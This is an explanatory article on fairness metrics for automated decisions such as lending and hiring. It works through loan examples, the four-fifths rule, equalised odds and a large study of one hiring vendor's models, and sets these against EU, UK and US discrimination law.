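# Choosing a fairness metric for automated decisions, and how the choice reduces or entrenches discrimination

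## Automated decisions, their errors and what counts as discrimination

An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly influences decisions about people, such as whether a bank lends to them, an employer interviews them or a welfare office investigates their claim. A fairness metric is a number that compares how such a system treats different groups or individuals. For example, it might compare the shares of women and men whom a lender approves, or how often the lender's software is wrong about each group. People who design educational tests have argued over such measures for decades, and machine learning researchers have since proposed dozens more, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness.

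A lending system can pass one fairness metric and fail another on the same applicants, so its developers have to choose which metric to use. Their choice affects who gets loans, and whether discrimination in the system is detected or a good score masks it.

### From data to a decision

Most of these systems learn from records. A lender, for example, has files on past borrowers that list facts about each one (income, credit history, existing debts) and a recorded result, called the outcome label, of whether they repaid. Developers train the system to predict this label and later test its predictions against it. Training finds patterns that connect the facts to the label, and the system uses them to produce a score. For a loan, the score estimates the probability that an applicant with these characteristics will repay.

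A lender turns a score into a decision by choosing a threshold, the score above which the system approves an applicant. Thresholds are common because, as Barocas and colleagues explain, once someone decides how bad each kind of mistake is, the rule with the lowest expected loss is generally a threshold on the probability of the outcome. That threshold is one half if a wrong approval and a wrong refusal are equally bad, but they rarely are. Suppose a lender earns $100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $900 on a loan that goes bad. Approving an applicant whose probability of repayment is *p* is profitable on average only if 100*p* is more than 900(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 0.9. A non-profit lender that minded more about turning away good borrowers would set a lower threshold with the same scores. The choice of threshold therefore reflects a judgement about how much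 each kind of mistake matters, even before anyone considers fairness.

### The four results, in one loan example

A yes-or-no decision can turn out in four ways. When a system decides on loan applications, a true positive is an applicant it approves who would repay, and a false positive is one it approves who would not repay. A false negative is an applicant it refuses who would repay, and a true negative is one it refuses who would not repay.

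Suppose two groups, each of 1,000 people, apply for loans. In group A, 600 people would repay, and in group B, 400 would. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome being predicted, in this case repayment, so the base rates are 60% and 40%. In each group, the system approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
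| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 480 | 320 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 120 | 80 |
| Would not repay, approved (false positives) | 80 | 120 |
| Would not repay, refused (true negatives) | 320 | 480 |
| Selection rate | 560/1,000 = 56% | 440/1,000 = 44% |
| True positive rate | 480/600 = 80% | 320/400 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 80/400 = 20% | 120/600 = 20% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 480/560 = 86% | 320/440 = 73% |

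The system meets some definitions of fairness and fails others. It exactly meets equalised odds, which requires both true and false positive rates to be the same across groups. It is also right about 800 people out of 1,000 in each group. But it does not select the two groups at equal rates. The impact ratio, which is group B's selection rate divided by group A's, is 440/560, or 0.79. The system also fails predictive parity, which requires selected people to have the outcome equally often in each group, because 86% of approved applicants in A repay, compared with 73% in B.

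The three tests give different results for the same decisions because the two groups have different base rates. A group's selection rate equals its true positive rate times its base rate, plus its false positive rate times the rest of the group: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 for A, and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 for B. Group B has fewer good borrowers to approve and more bad risks to approve by mistake. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) shows that no useful system can meet all three requirements at once when base rates differ, so better engineering cannot solve the problem.

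The loan example from Garg and colleagues has 60 applicants in an orange group, of whom 40 would repay, and 40 in a blue group, of whom 20 would. Their imaginary model approves 60% of the orange group and 30% of the blue, an impact ratio of 0.5. Impact ratios alone don't show that this case differs in kind from the one in the table above. In the loan example, an applicant who would repay has a 70% chance of approval if orange and 40% if blue, while in the table such an applicant has the same 80% chance in either group.

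Both examples rely on knowing which of the refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender never finds out. A prediction can also change the outcome it is about. Barocas and colleagues point out that a prediction that a student will drop out may bring help that keeps the student enrolled.

### When selection is a burden

An automated decision can give someone a benefit, such as a loan, or impose a burden, such as a fraud investigation or detention. When the decision imposes a burden, the "positive" outcome the system predicts is usually something bad, such as a new crime.

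The loan system can also be described as a detector of defaulters, so that the outcome is default and selection means refusal. The decisions stay the same, but the good borrowers whom the system refuses, 120 in group A and 80 in group B, change from false negatives to false positives. Group B now has the highest selection rate, at 56%, which is a disadvantage because being selected means being refused a loan.

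The choice of which outcome to call positive matters most for equal opportunity, which requires only that true positive rates be the same across groups. If repayment is the positive outcome, equal opportunity protects good borrowers. If default is the positive outcome, it guarantees only that the system identifies the same share of defaulters in each group, and a developer who wants to protect good borrowers has to compare false positive rates instead. Barocas and colleagues call this switch "a frequent source of terminological confusion", so it helps to check which outcome a published figure treats as positive before drawing conclusions from it.

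### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin, defines both. Direct discrimination occurs where someone treats one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs where an apparently neutral rule or practice would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are "appropriate and necessary". The UK's *Equality Act 2010* makes the same distinction for more characteristics, including age, disability, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation. The corresponding American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

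A lender that required a higher score from one racial group than from another would be discriminating directly. Requiring different scores to help the group with the lower approval rate might, on its face, also be direct discrimination, which is why the law limits how developers may repair a gap. A lender that applied one rule to everybody could still discriminate indirectly, and metrics can be used as evidence of this. The Council's directive expressly allows national rules that let claimants prove indirect discrimination with statistics. An impact ratio of 0.79 is relevant to whether the rule causes a particular disadvantage, but not to whether the lender can justify the rule, which is the other half of the test.

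The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US federal regulator, recently narrowed what counts as discrimination in credit. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) recounts how the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment and later in housing, but concludes that the credit statute does not allow them. The bureau's rule now covers neutral criteria only where a lender intentionally designs or applies them as stand-ins for a protected characteristic. This change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

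### Why deleting the protected characteristic does not settle it

Software that never sees an applicant's race can still discriminate by race, because other data can stand in for it. An input that carries information about a protected characteristic is a proxy for that characteristic. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, the course book from Stanford's MS&E 125, uses ZIP codes (US postal codes) as its example. Where ZIP codes correlate with both race and the outcome, a model without race as an input can still produce different predictions for different racial groups.

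Proxies can be subtle. Barocas and colleagues mention visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female when they wrote. One such signal is nearly useless for guessing a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many, and together they allow a good guess. If a model relied on sex and a developer removes that column and retrains it, the new model will tend to reconstruct sex from these signals and make essentially the same decisions.

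A recent case shows what a proxy can look like. In July 2025, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* described the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's allegations against the lender Earnest. The company's model used the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate of loan default associated with a particular college. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), Earnest gave this rate a weighted subscore in its model for refinancing student loans, and the office alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to be refused or given worse terms. The rate does not include race, but it can count against a careful borrower because of what other people from the same college did. The office also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. The case ended in a settlement, and no court ruled on the allegations.

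Deleting group information can also make matters worse. COMPAS is a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to a University of Toronto course page, women with a given COMPAS score reoffend less than men with the same score, so a score that ignores sex overstates the risk that a woman will reoffend. A lender with no information about applicants' groups cannot fill in the table above, so it cannot find or close a gap between them.

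### Measured and actual discrimination

Measured discrimination is the gap on a chosen metric, while actual discrimination is wrongful disadvantage that people suffer because of their group. Either can occur without the other.

*Common fairness metrics*, from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, recounts a well-known gap in 1973 graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men who applied were more likely than women to get in. The pattern mostly disappeared within individual departments, with four of the 85 showing bias against women and six showing bias against men. Women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. That explanation depends on whether it is right to compare within departments, though. Barocas and colleagues warn of an employer who requires more education than the job needs because one group has less of it. The figures would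 not show this discrimination if they compared only the applicants who met the requirement.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) raises concern about the reverse case, discrimination without a gap in selection rates. A model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel. Selection rates are then equal, even though individuals face different rules depending on their group.

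Some wrongs also go undetected by any comparison between groups. Suppose the lender tossed a coin for each applicant. True positive, false positive and selection rates would all be about 50% in both groups, so the lender would satisfy both equalised odds and equal selection rates. Half of all good borrowers would still be refused for no reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates comparative complaints from non-comparative ones, and these borrowers have a non-comparative complaint because it does not depend on how anyone else fared.

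The table cannot show whether the loan system discriminates. If group B's base rate is low because earlier lenders shut its members out of credit, the 0.79 reflects an injustice that the system continues, and the perfect score on equalised odds hides it. If the repayment records are skewed, even the 80% and 20% are wrong. Fairlearn treats this as a question of construct validity, the social science term for whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. Nobody can observe fairness directly, so anyone who uses a number to measure it has to argue that the number tracks it.

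### Where the metric enters development

Developers use fairness metrics at several stages, not just for a final check, and each use changes the system that people eventually face.

Anyone who chooses between candidate models is choosing a fairness metric, knowingly or not. A rival to the loan system might approve 500 people in each group, of whom 450 would repay in A and 350 in B. Both models are right about 800 people in 1,000 in each group, so neither is more accurate. The rival has equal selection rates, but a good borrower now has a 75% chance of approval in A and an 87.5% chance in B. The rival is also further from predictive parity than the loan system, since 90% of the people it approves in A would repay, against 70% in B.

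Developers can also build a metric into training as a constraint, so that the learning procedure searches for the most accurate model that satisfies it. Leaving the constraint out is also a choice. Barocas and colleagues explain that ordinary training tends towards scores that are equally reliable in each group, which generally means unequal error rates where base rates differ.

Thresholds are set after training and can be adjusted without retraining the model, so this method suits systems already in use. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applies a single threshold-adjusting step to eight real-world evaluations, including one on loans from Lending Club. Such adjustments can still affect many people. To bring both groups in the loan example to 500 approvals, the lender has to approve 60 fewer people in A and 60 more in B. A developer aiming for equalised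 odds would change none of those decisions.

Ferrara describes the standard practice for testing a system before release, which is to pick one metric, compute it on a test set, and compare the result with a fixed cut-off such as four-fifths, a rule of thumb from US employment regulation. The loan system fails at 0.79. With eight more approvals in group B, the ratio would be 448/560, exactly 0.8, and the system would pass. A fresh sample of 1,000 people from each group could easily land on either side of the cut-off by chance, which is part of why Ferrara wants statistical tests in place of single figures.

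Once a system is in use, the choice of metric determines how soon anyone notices a problem. A lender can compute selection rates the day it makes its decisions, but to compute true positive rates it has to wait until borrowers repay or default, which may take years.

Researchers and practitioners focus on some of these stages more than others. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined 204 code repositories that use ready-made fairness tools and found that 63% applied them before training and 43% after evaluating the model. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) sorted 95 studies by stage: 34 dealt with monitoring and retraining, 31 with model development, and only six with defining the problem. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025) found that writing by practitioners also focuses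 on training, followed by monitoring. Yet problem definition is the stage at which someone chooses "repaid" as the outcome to predict, and every rate in the loan table except the selection rate depends on that choice.

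## Equal selection rates

A system has equal selection rates when it selects the same share of every group. For the loan system, this would mean that members of both groups have the same probability of approval, or P(approved | A) = P(approved | B). Researchers also call this requirement demographic parity, statistical parity or independence. The term "independence" comes from probability theory and means here that knowing an applicant's group would not help anyone guess the decision.

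Systems that produce scores can meet a stricter version, which Fairlearn defines as requiring that the same share of each group score above the threshold at every possible threshold. A lender whose scores met this version could raise or lower its approval threshold without opening a gap in approval rates. If a lender has matched approval rates at only one threshold, the gap may return when it moves the threshold.

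### Difference and ratio

Few real systems select groups at exactly equal rates, so developers need to measure how far apart the rates are. They can subtract the lowest rate from the highest, where a result of 0 means the rates are equal, or divide the lowest by the highest, where a result of 1 means they are equal. The loan system approves 56% of group A and 44% of group B, so the difference is 12 percentage points and the ratio is 0.79.

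The difference and the ratio can give opposite impressions of the same decisions. Suppose another lender approves 95% of group A and 90% of group B:

| | Group A | Group B | Difference | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 0.95 |
| Refused | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2 |

Members of group B are twice as likely to be refused, even though the approval ratio of 0.95 is close to 1. The difference is 5 percentage points for both approvals and refusals. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, point out that the ratio changes when "yes" and "no" are swapped, but they wrongly give the new ratio as the reciprocal of the old one, which here would be about 1.06 instead of 2.

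This problem does not show up in the loan system from the previous section. Its refusal rates are 44% and 56%, so the lower rate divided by the higher is 0.79, the same as for approvals. The two ratios match only because the system's two approval rates add up to 100%.

The difference between selection rates can also mislead, because it doesn't reflect how rare selection is. A fraud detector that flags 2% of one group and 0.5% of another has a difference of only 1.5 percentage points, although it flags the first group at four times the rate. Neither the difference nor the ratio is a good summary by itself, but readers can calculate both if an auditor publishes each group's selection rate and size.

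### Comparing people within a stratum

A lender might object that its two groups of applicants differ. The conditional version of the metric allows for this by requiring equal selection rates only among people who share a relevant feature, such as the job they applied for or their qualifications. Each set of people who share the feature is called a stratum.

Suppose the 2,000 applicants in the loan example differ in the length of their credit history:

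| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 476 of 700 approved (68%) | 272 of 400 approved (68%) |
| Short credit history | 84 of 300 approved (28%) | 168 of 600 approved (28%) |
| Everyone | 560 of 1,000 approved (56%) | 440 of 1,000 approved (44%) |

Among people with the same length of history, the lender approves each group at the same rate. The whole 12-point gap arises because more members of group B have short histories. The Berkeley admissions gap similarly shrank when researchers compared men and women within departments.

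Whether this clears the lender depends on whether a short credit history is a good reason to refuse someone. If the length of a credit history predicts default well and group B's members have shorter histories because they are younger, the lender has a reasonable case. If group B's histories are short because banks used to turn its members away, the difference in credit history explains the gap but doesn't justify it.

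Anyone who uses the conditional version therefore has to defend the choice of strata, since a lender can choose strata that favour it. Software that doesn't take the applicant's group as an input makes the same decision for any two people with identical inputs. If each stratum contains only people with identical inputs, such software passes automatically, even if half the inputs are proxies for race. Splitting applicants by whether they would repay turns the conditional version into equalised odds.

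### No need for outcome labels

The strongest argument for comparing selection rates is that the calculation does not use the outcome label. An auditor needs to know only who applied, which group each applicant belongs to and whom the system selected. Every other rate in the loan table requires knowing who would have repaid, which a lender learns late or never.

The argument is stronger still when the labels exist but are wrong. If a firm's managers have long given women worse appraisals than they deserved, a hiring model trained on those appraisals will reject good female applicants, and an error rate calculated from the same appraisals will count many of those rejections as correct. An auditor can still find the gap in selection rates. Fairlearn describes two situations in which the metric makes sense: the data misrepresent the world, as in this example, or they accurately describe an unjust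 world. Its example of the second is a system that correctly predicts more recorded crime in places that have long been overpoliced.

Some systems have no usable label. The hiring vendor pymetrics, whose models are examined in a study described below, trained them to distinguish a client's current employees from other people in its database. Nobody recorded how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, so an auditor could have compared the groups' selection rates but not their true positive rates.

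### When the groups really differ

The usual objection is that the metric ignores real differences in the outcome, so a more accurate system can score worse when base rates differ. A lender that approved exactly the people who will repay would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.67. The loan system, which makes mistakes, has a ratio of 0.79, and a lender that tossed a coin would have a ratio of about 1.

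Closing the gap would also be expensive. At the earlier figures of $100 earned on a repaid loan and $900 lost on a default, this lender makes $100,000 from its 1,000 loans. If it had to approve 500 people in each group, it would turn away 100 good borrowers in A and lend to 100 people in B who would default, and its profit would fall to zero. It would do better to approve 400 in each group and make $80,000. Selection rates would then be equal, but the lender would be refusing 200 good borrowers in A without helping anyone in B.

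This objection is sometimes decisive. A breast cancer clinic that referred men and women for biopsies at equal rates would be practising bad medicine, because the disease is far rarer in men. In lending and hiring, the objection's strength depends on how good the evidence is that the recorded difference is real, and on whether the decision-maker may fairly act on it. People who agree on every number in the loan table can still disagree about whether a lender's job is to predict repayment under existing conditions or whether it should avoid passing on a disadvantage that earlier lenders created. Choosing equal selection rates means accepting the second view, at least in part.

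### Careless selection

The metric also doesn't constrain which members of a group a system selects. Fairlearn quotes an example from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in which a company hires carefully from group A and carelessly from group B, but at the same rate. The company satisfies the metric, but its recruits from group B do worse in the job, which gives the whole group a bad track record.

For example, suppose the lender approves 500 people in group A after careful checks, and 450 of them repay. In group B it approves 500 people by drawing lots. Since 40% of group B would repay, about 200 of these borrowers do. The selection rates are both 50%, so the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. But 90% of the borrowers in A repaid, against 40% of those in B. Under the original loan system, which had a ratio of 0.79, 73% of the people approved in B repaid. About 300 members of group B now have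 a default on their record, and a model trained on the lender's files will rate group B as a higher risk.

This can happen without anyone intending it. If most of a lender's past borrowers came from group A, its model may rank members of A well and members of B poorly. A developer who then lowers the threshold for B until the approval rates match has selected carelessly from B without knowing it. Only the outcomes could reveal the problem, and the metric does not use them, though its main advantage comes from the same omission.

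Fairlearn concludes that equal selection rates may be a poor constraint to build into training, although they can help to assess how a system distributes opportunities. That seems right, because a gap in selection rates is a reason to look for its cause, and a developer who forces the gap to zero may never find out what caused it.

### The four-fifths rule

US employment regulators have used differences in selection rates as a reason to investigate for decades. In August 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice issued joint guidelines on how employers choose staff, published as the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The guidelines contain what is now called the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths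 of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a procedure disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). If an employer hires 50% of White applicants and no group has a higher rate, agencies will generally treat a rate below 40% for any other group as evidence of adverse impact.

The words "generally" and "evidence" matter because the guidelines then qualify the rule in both directions, in a paragraph that Watkins and colleagues reprint in full. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap might not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, or if a recruitment drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable,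 the agencies may look at results over a longer period or from the same procedure used elsewhere in similar circumstances.

A statistical significance test asks how easily chance alone could produce a gap as large as the one observed. One common version divides the gap by the amount of variation that chance would normally cause:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the groups' true chances of selection were equal, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about one time in 20. By convention, a gap that gives a *z* outside that range is statistically significant.

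For the loan system, *z* is 0.12/0.0224, or about 5.4, so chance is a very poor explanation of the gap. If each group had only 50 applicants and the lender approved 28 and 22 of them, the ratio would still be 0.79, but *z* would be 1.2, which is not significant. The lender with approval rates of 95% and 90% has a ratio far above four-fifths, yet with 1,000 applicants in each group its *z* is about 4.2. The test and the ratio measure different things, since a tiny gap becomes significant if enough people apply, and a ratio far below four-fifths can come from a handful of decisions.

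Courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, according to Watkins and colleagues, who describe the rule as a tool for regulators with limited resources. But different significance tests can give conflicting results. In a 2016 case against San Francisco, one side's expert used Fisher's exact test and found no significant gap, while the other side's expert used a chi-square test and found one.

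The guidelines apply to employment decisions but don't cover claims about age or disability. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how employment discrimination law might apply to selection tools that use AI. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines are unlawful, according to the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

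### From a rule of thumb to a definition of fairness

Software developers took up the four-fifths rule without most of these qualifications. Watkins and colleagues trace the change to a 2015 computer science paper by Michael Feldman and others, which defined a dataset as having "disparate impact" if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes is no more than 0.8 times the majority's. Under the legal doctrine of the same name, a statistical gap is only the start of a case, whereas the formula requires nothing more.

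Watkins and colleagues list several differences between the formula and the original rule. The formula turns what certain agencies will usually take as evidence into a definition, and it extends a rule about employment to any decision. It also compares only two groups, whereas the rule compares each group with the one that has the highest rate, and this change can reverse the result. Suppose a company hires 50% of White applicants, 60% of Asian applicants and 30% of Black applicants. Under the original rule, the Black rate is half the highest rate, far below the threshold. If a developer combines equal numbers of Asian and Black applicants into one minority group, that group's rate is 45%, which is 0.9 times the White rate, so the company passes.

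The rule also misleads when selection is a burden. If a developer applies it mechanically to a fraud detector, it identifies the group that the detector flags least often as the disadvantaged one.

Six of the seven fairness toolkits that Watkins and colleagues examined in February 2022 suggested the 80% threshold. The documentation for Aequitas, a toolkit with more than 80,000 downloads, also applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other metrics, including false positive rates, and described a system within that range as fair. A tutorial for IBM's AI Fairness 360 applied an equivalent test to data on medical spending. The seventh toolkit, Fairlearn, did not suggest the threshold, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for one in its documentation, failed to find it, and used the 80% threshold from IBM's instead.

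The criticism is partly about terminology, but people do mistake the 0.8 convention for the law. The documentation for Audit-AI, a toolkit from pymetrics, called a ratio above 0.8 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Fairlearn warns that a passing ratio can give developers a false sense of legal safety. Developers may also stop investigating too early, because one ratio for a whole system may hide large gaps within it.

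### How a combined ratio can hide a gap

Suppose a vendor's software screens applicants for two jobs. It recommends 80% of everybody who applies for the first job. For the second, it recommends 50% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio of lower rate to higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 400 of 500 (80%) | 640 of 800 (80%) | 1.00 |
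| Job 2 | 250 of 500 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | 650 of 1,000 (65%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 0.93 |

Black applicants for the second job have a much lower chance of being selected than White applicants. The combined figures in the bottom row don't show this because most Black applicants applied for the job that was easier to get. On those figures alone, the software easily passes the four-fifths rule and Black applicants do slightly better.

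Overall selection rates can also be equal because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, give the example of software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Its overall selection rates for men and women could be identical.

### Four million applications to one vendor's models

Bommasani and colleagues tested for this kind of masking in real hiring decisions. They obtained records from the vendor pymetrics, covering 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

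Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 earned a recommendation. About 42% of applications fell below the threshold. Employers made the final decisions, but a position attracted 2,404 applications on average, so they were unlikely to look at applicants without a recommendation.

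This vendor aimed to remove bias from each model before release. Outside researchers whom it paid to inspect seven of its models found that it had constrained all seven during training to avoid adverse impact. Its own researchers had also published an analysis of selection rates across all applications, which showed no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule.

Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they combined all the positions. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, above 0.8.

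They then examined each position, because adverse impact is assessed job by job under the 1978 guidelines. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group only if the group's selection rate was less than 0.8 times the highest group's rate and the gap was statistically significant on the *z* test above. They left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants of known race.

| | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to these positions |
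|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The correction is needed because a researcher who tests hundreds of positions will find some significant gaps by luck, even if every model treats the groups alike. The study used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the results from least to most likely to arise by luck and sets a stricter threshold than usual for all but the last. With 772 tests, the threshold for the result ranked 100th is a probability of about 0.0065, compared with 0.05 for a single test. The procedure keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to at most 5%, or about four of the 82.

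Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figure of 17.6% may be just as relevant to enforcement, since a regulator may investigate one employer about one position and has no reason to correct for hundreds of tests elsewhere.

The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, and 30.70% of all Black applicants applied to at least one of them. These positions are a tenth of those tested but account for a quarter of the applications, partly because popular positions supply more data, which makes a real gap easier to detect. If the models for these positions had recommended Black applicants at the highest group's rate, 11,513 more of their applications would have been recommended. That would have raised the overall rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, higher than the White rate. The gap in these positions was therefore large enough to account for the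 entire difference in the combined figures, but the combined ratio still passed.

Even grouping positions by type of work hid most of the adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, just above the 0.8 cut-off, although one in six of the positions tested had adverse impact on them after correction. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

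### How far the findings go

The biggest weakness in the data is that about 60% of applicants did not report their race, in many cases because the employer had not allowed pymetrics to ask. As a result, 974 of the 1,746 positions had too little data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants, and the 10.62% describes only the other 772. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have undercounted the affected positions and people, which is very likely true of the raw numbers. But the percentage could be too high or too low, because the positions with enough data may not resemble the others, and people who report their race may not resemble those who don't.

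The study also does not show that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs or how well the models predicted this, and they could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. They also did not know whom the employers hired. They could still measure adverse impact, because calculating selection rates requires none of this information.

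The study also doesn't explain why models that a vendor had constrained to avoid adverse impact still produced it. The vendor may have been able to test a model only on people already in its database, while the people who later applied for a particular job were a different mix. If so, a model's selection rate in testing is a poor guide to its rate in use, and auditors have to measure again once real applicants arrive.

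### Which level to compare

Breaking the figures down into smaller units revealed a gap in the hiring data but largely explained one away at Berkeley, so it does not consistently make a system look better or worse. It is more useful to choose the unit by where the decision is made. An applicant for an engineering job competes with other applicants for that job, and she gains nothing if the same vendor's software selects people like her at a high rate for warehouse jobs in another state. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position, and they criticise guidance on New York City's hiring audit law for a worked example that appears to merge data from several employers.

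Comparing selection rates within each job can also miss discrimination. If a company steers women towards its worst-paid jobs but treats all applicants for each job alike, every job will pass and the steering will show up only in the company-wide figures. An auditor with data for both levels should check both, though the comparisons within jobs will include fewer people.

Some harms do not show up at either level. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied for four positions through pymetrics received no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42%, only about 3% would have received none. Part of the reason is that the vendor stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so someone who scored poorly with one model was likely to score poorly with the next. In a few cases, different employers were using the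 same model.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every company was close to what independent decisions would produce. The difference may reflect the shared vendor, although the real applicants may also have chosen jobs that did not suit them. The researchers also ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. People who were rejected everywhere had usually applied for only a few jobs, but they could not have known which other models would have recommended them. The vendor could have equalised the selection rates of every racial group in every position and still repeatedly rejected the same individuals.

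## Equal error rates

Error rates, unlike selection rates, take account of who would have repaid. An auditor sorts people by whether they repaid or defaulted, then compares the groups' error rates separately for each outcome.

### Equalised odds and its two halves

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined the two best-known versions. Equalised odds requires that, among people with the same outcome, the decision be independent of group. For a loan, this means two equations:

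P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B)

P(approved | would not repay, A) = P(approved | would not repay, B)

The first equation makes true positive rates equal across groups, and the second does the same for false positive rates. Equal opportunity keeps only the first. Because it is a weaker requirement, it usually costs the lender less. Others keep only the second, mostly where being selected is a burden, and call it equality of false positive rates.

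Unlike equal selection rates, equalised odds never rules out perfect predictions. Hardt and colleagues also wanted to change who bears the consequences of bad predictions. If a model works well only for the majority, its developer has to find better data on the minority or accept worse decisions about everybody else.

### The same mistakes, counted differently

Two other measures sound like error rates but use different denominators. One is the share of a whole group that the system wrongly selects, sometimes called the false positive share, which Amsterdam used for a welfare system. The other is the share of selected people whom the system wrongly selected, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. The loan system gives these results, with the matching figures for wrongful refusals:

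| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad risks whom the lender approves** | 80 | 120 |
| as a share of all bad risks (false positive rate) | 20% | 20% |
| as a share of the whole group | 8% | 12% |
| as a share of everyone approved | 14% | 27% |
| **Good borrowers whom the lender refuses** | 120 | 80 |
| as a share of all good borrowers (false negative rate) | 20% | 20% |
| as a share of the whole group | 12% | 8% |
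| as a share of everyone refused | 27% | 14% |

The false negative rate is 100% minus the true positive rate, so equal opportunity makes it equal across groups too. A good borrower has an 80% chance of approval in either group, but someone who looked only at the last two rows would conclude that the lender is harder on group A.

Published definitions of error rates are not always reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to have the trait, but that is the false discovery rate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes equal opportunity as equal false positive rates, because it counts the bad outcome as the positive one.

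The choice of denominator matters even more when the outcome is rare. Suppose a fraud detector screens two districts of 10,000 claimants each, with 200 fraudsters in the first and 100 in the second. It flags 80% of fraudsters and 5% of honest claimants in both. Because nearly everyone is honest, the false positive rate and the share of all claimants wrongly flagged are almost the same, at about 5%. But honest claimants make up 75% of those flagged in the first district and 86% in the second. An honest claimant is equally likely to be flagged in either district, but a larger share of investigators' visits will be wasted in the second.

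### Who bears the error

A developer who can equalise only one error rate has to decide which mistake matters more. When a lender refuses a good borrower, the borrower loses out, which is the reason for equalising true positive rates, known as equal opportunity. In a fraud investigation, the false positive rate is the natural one to compare, because the person harmed is an honest claimant who comes under suspicion. In medical screening, the person harmed is often a sick patient whom the test misses, which again favours comparing true positive rates.

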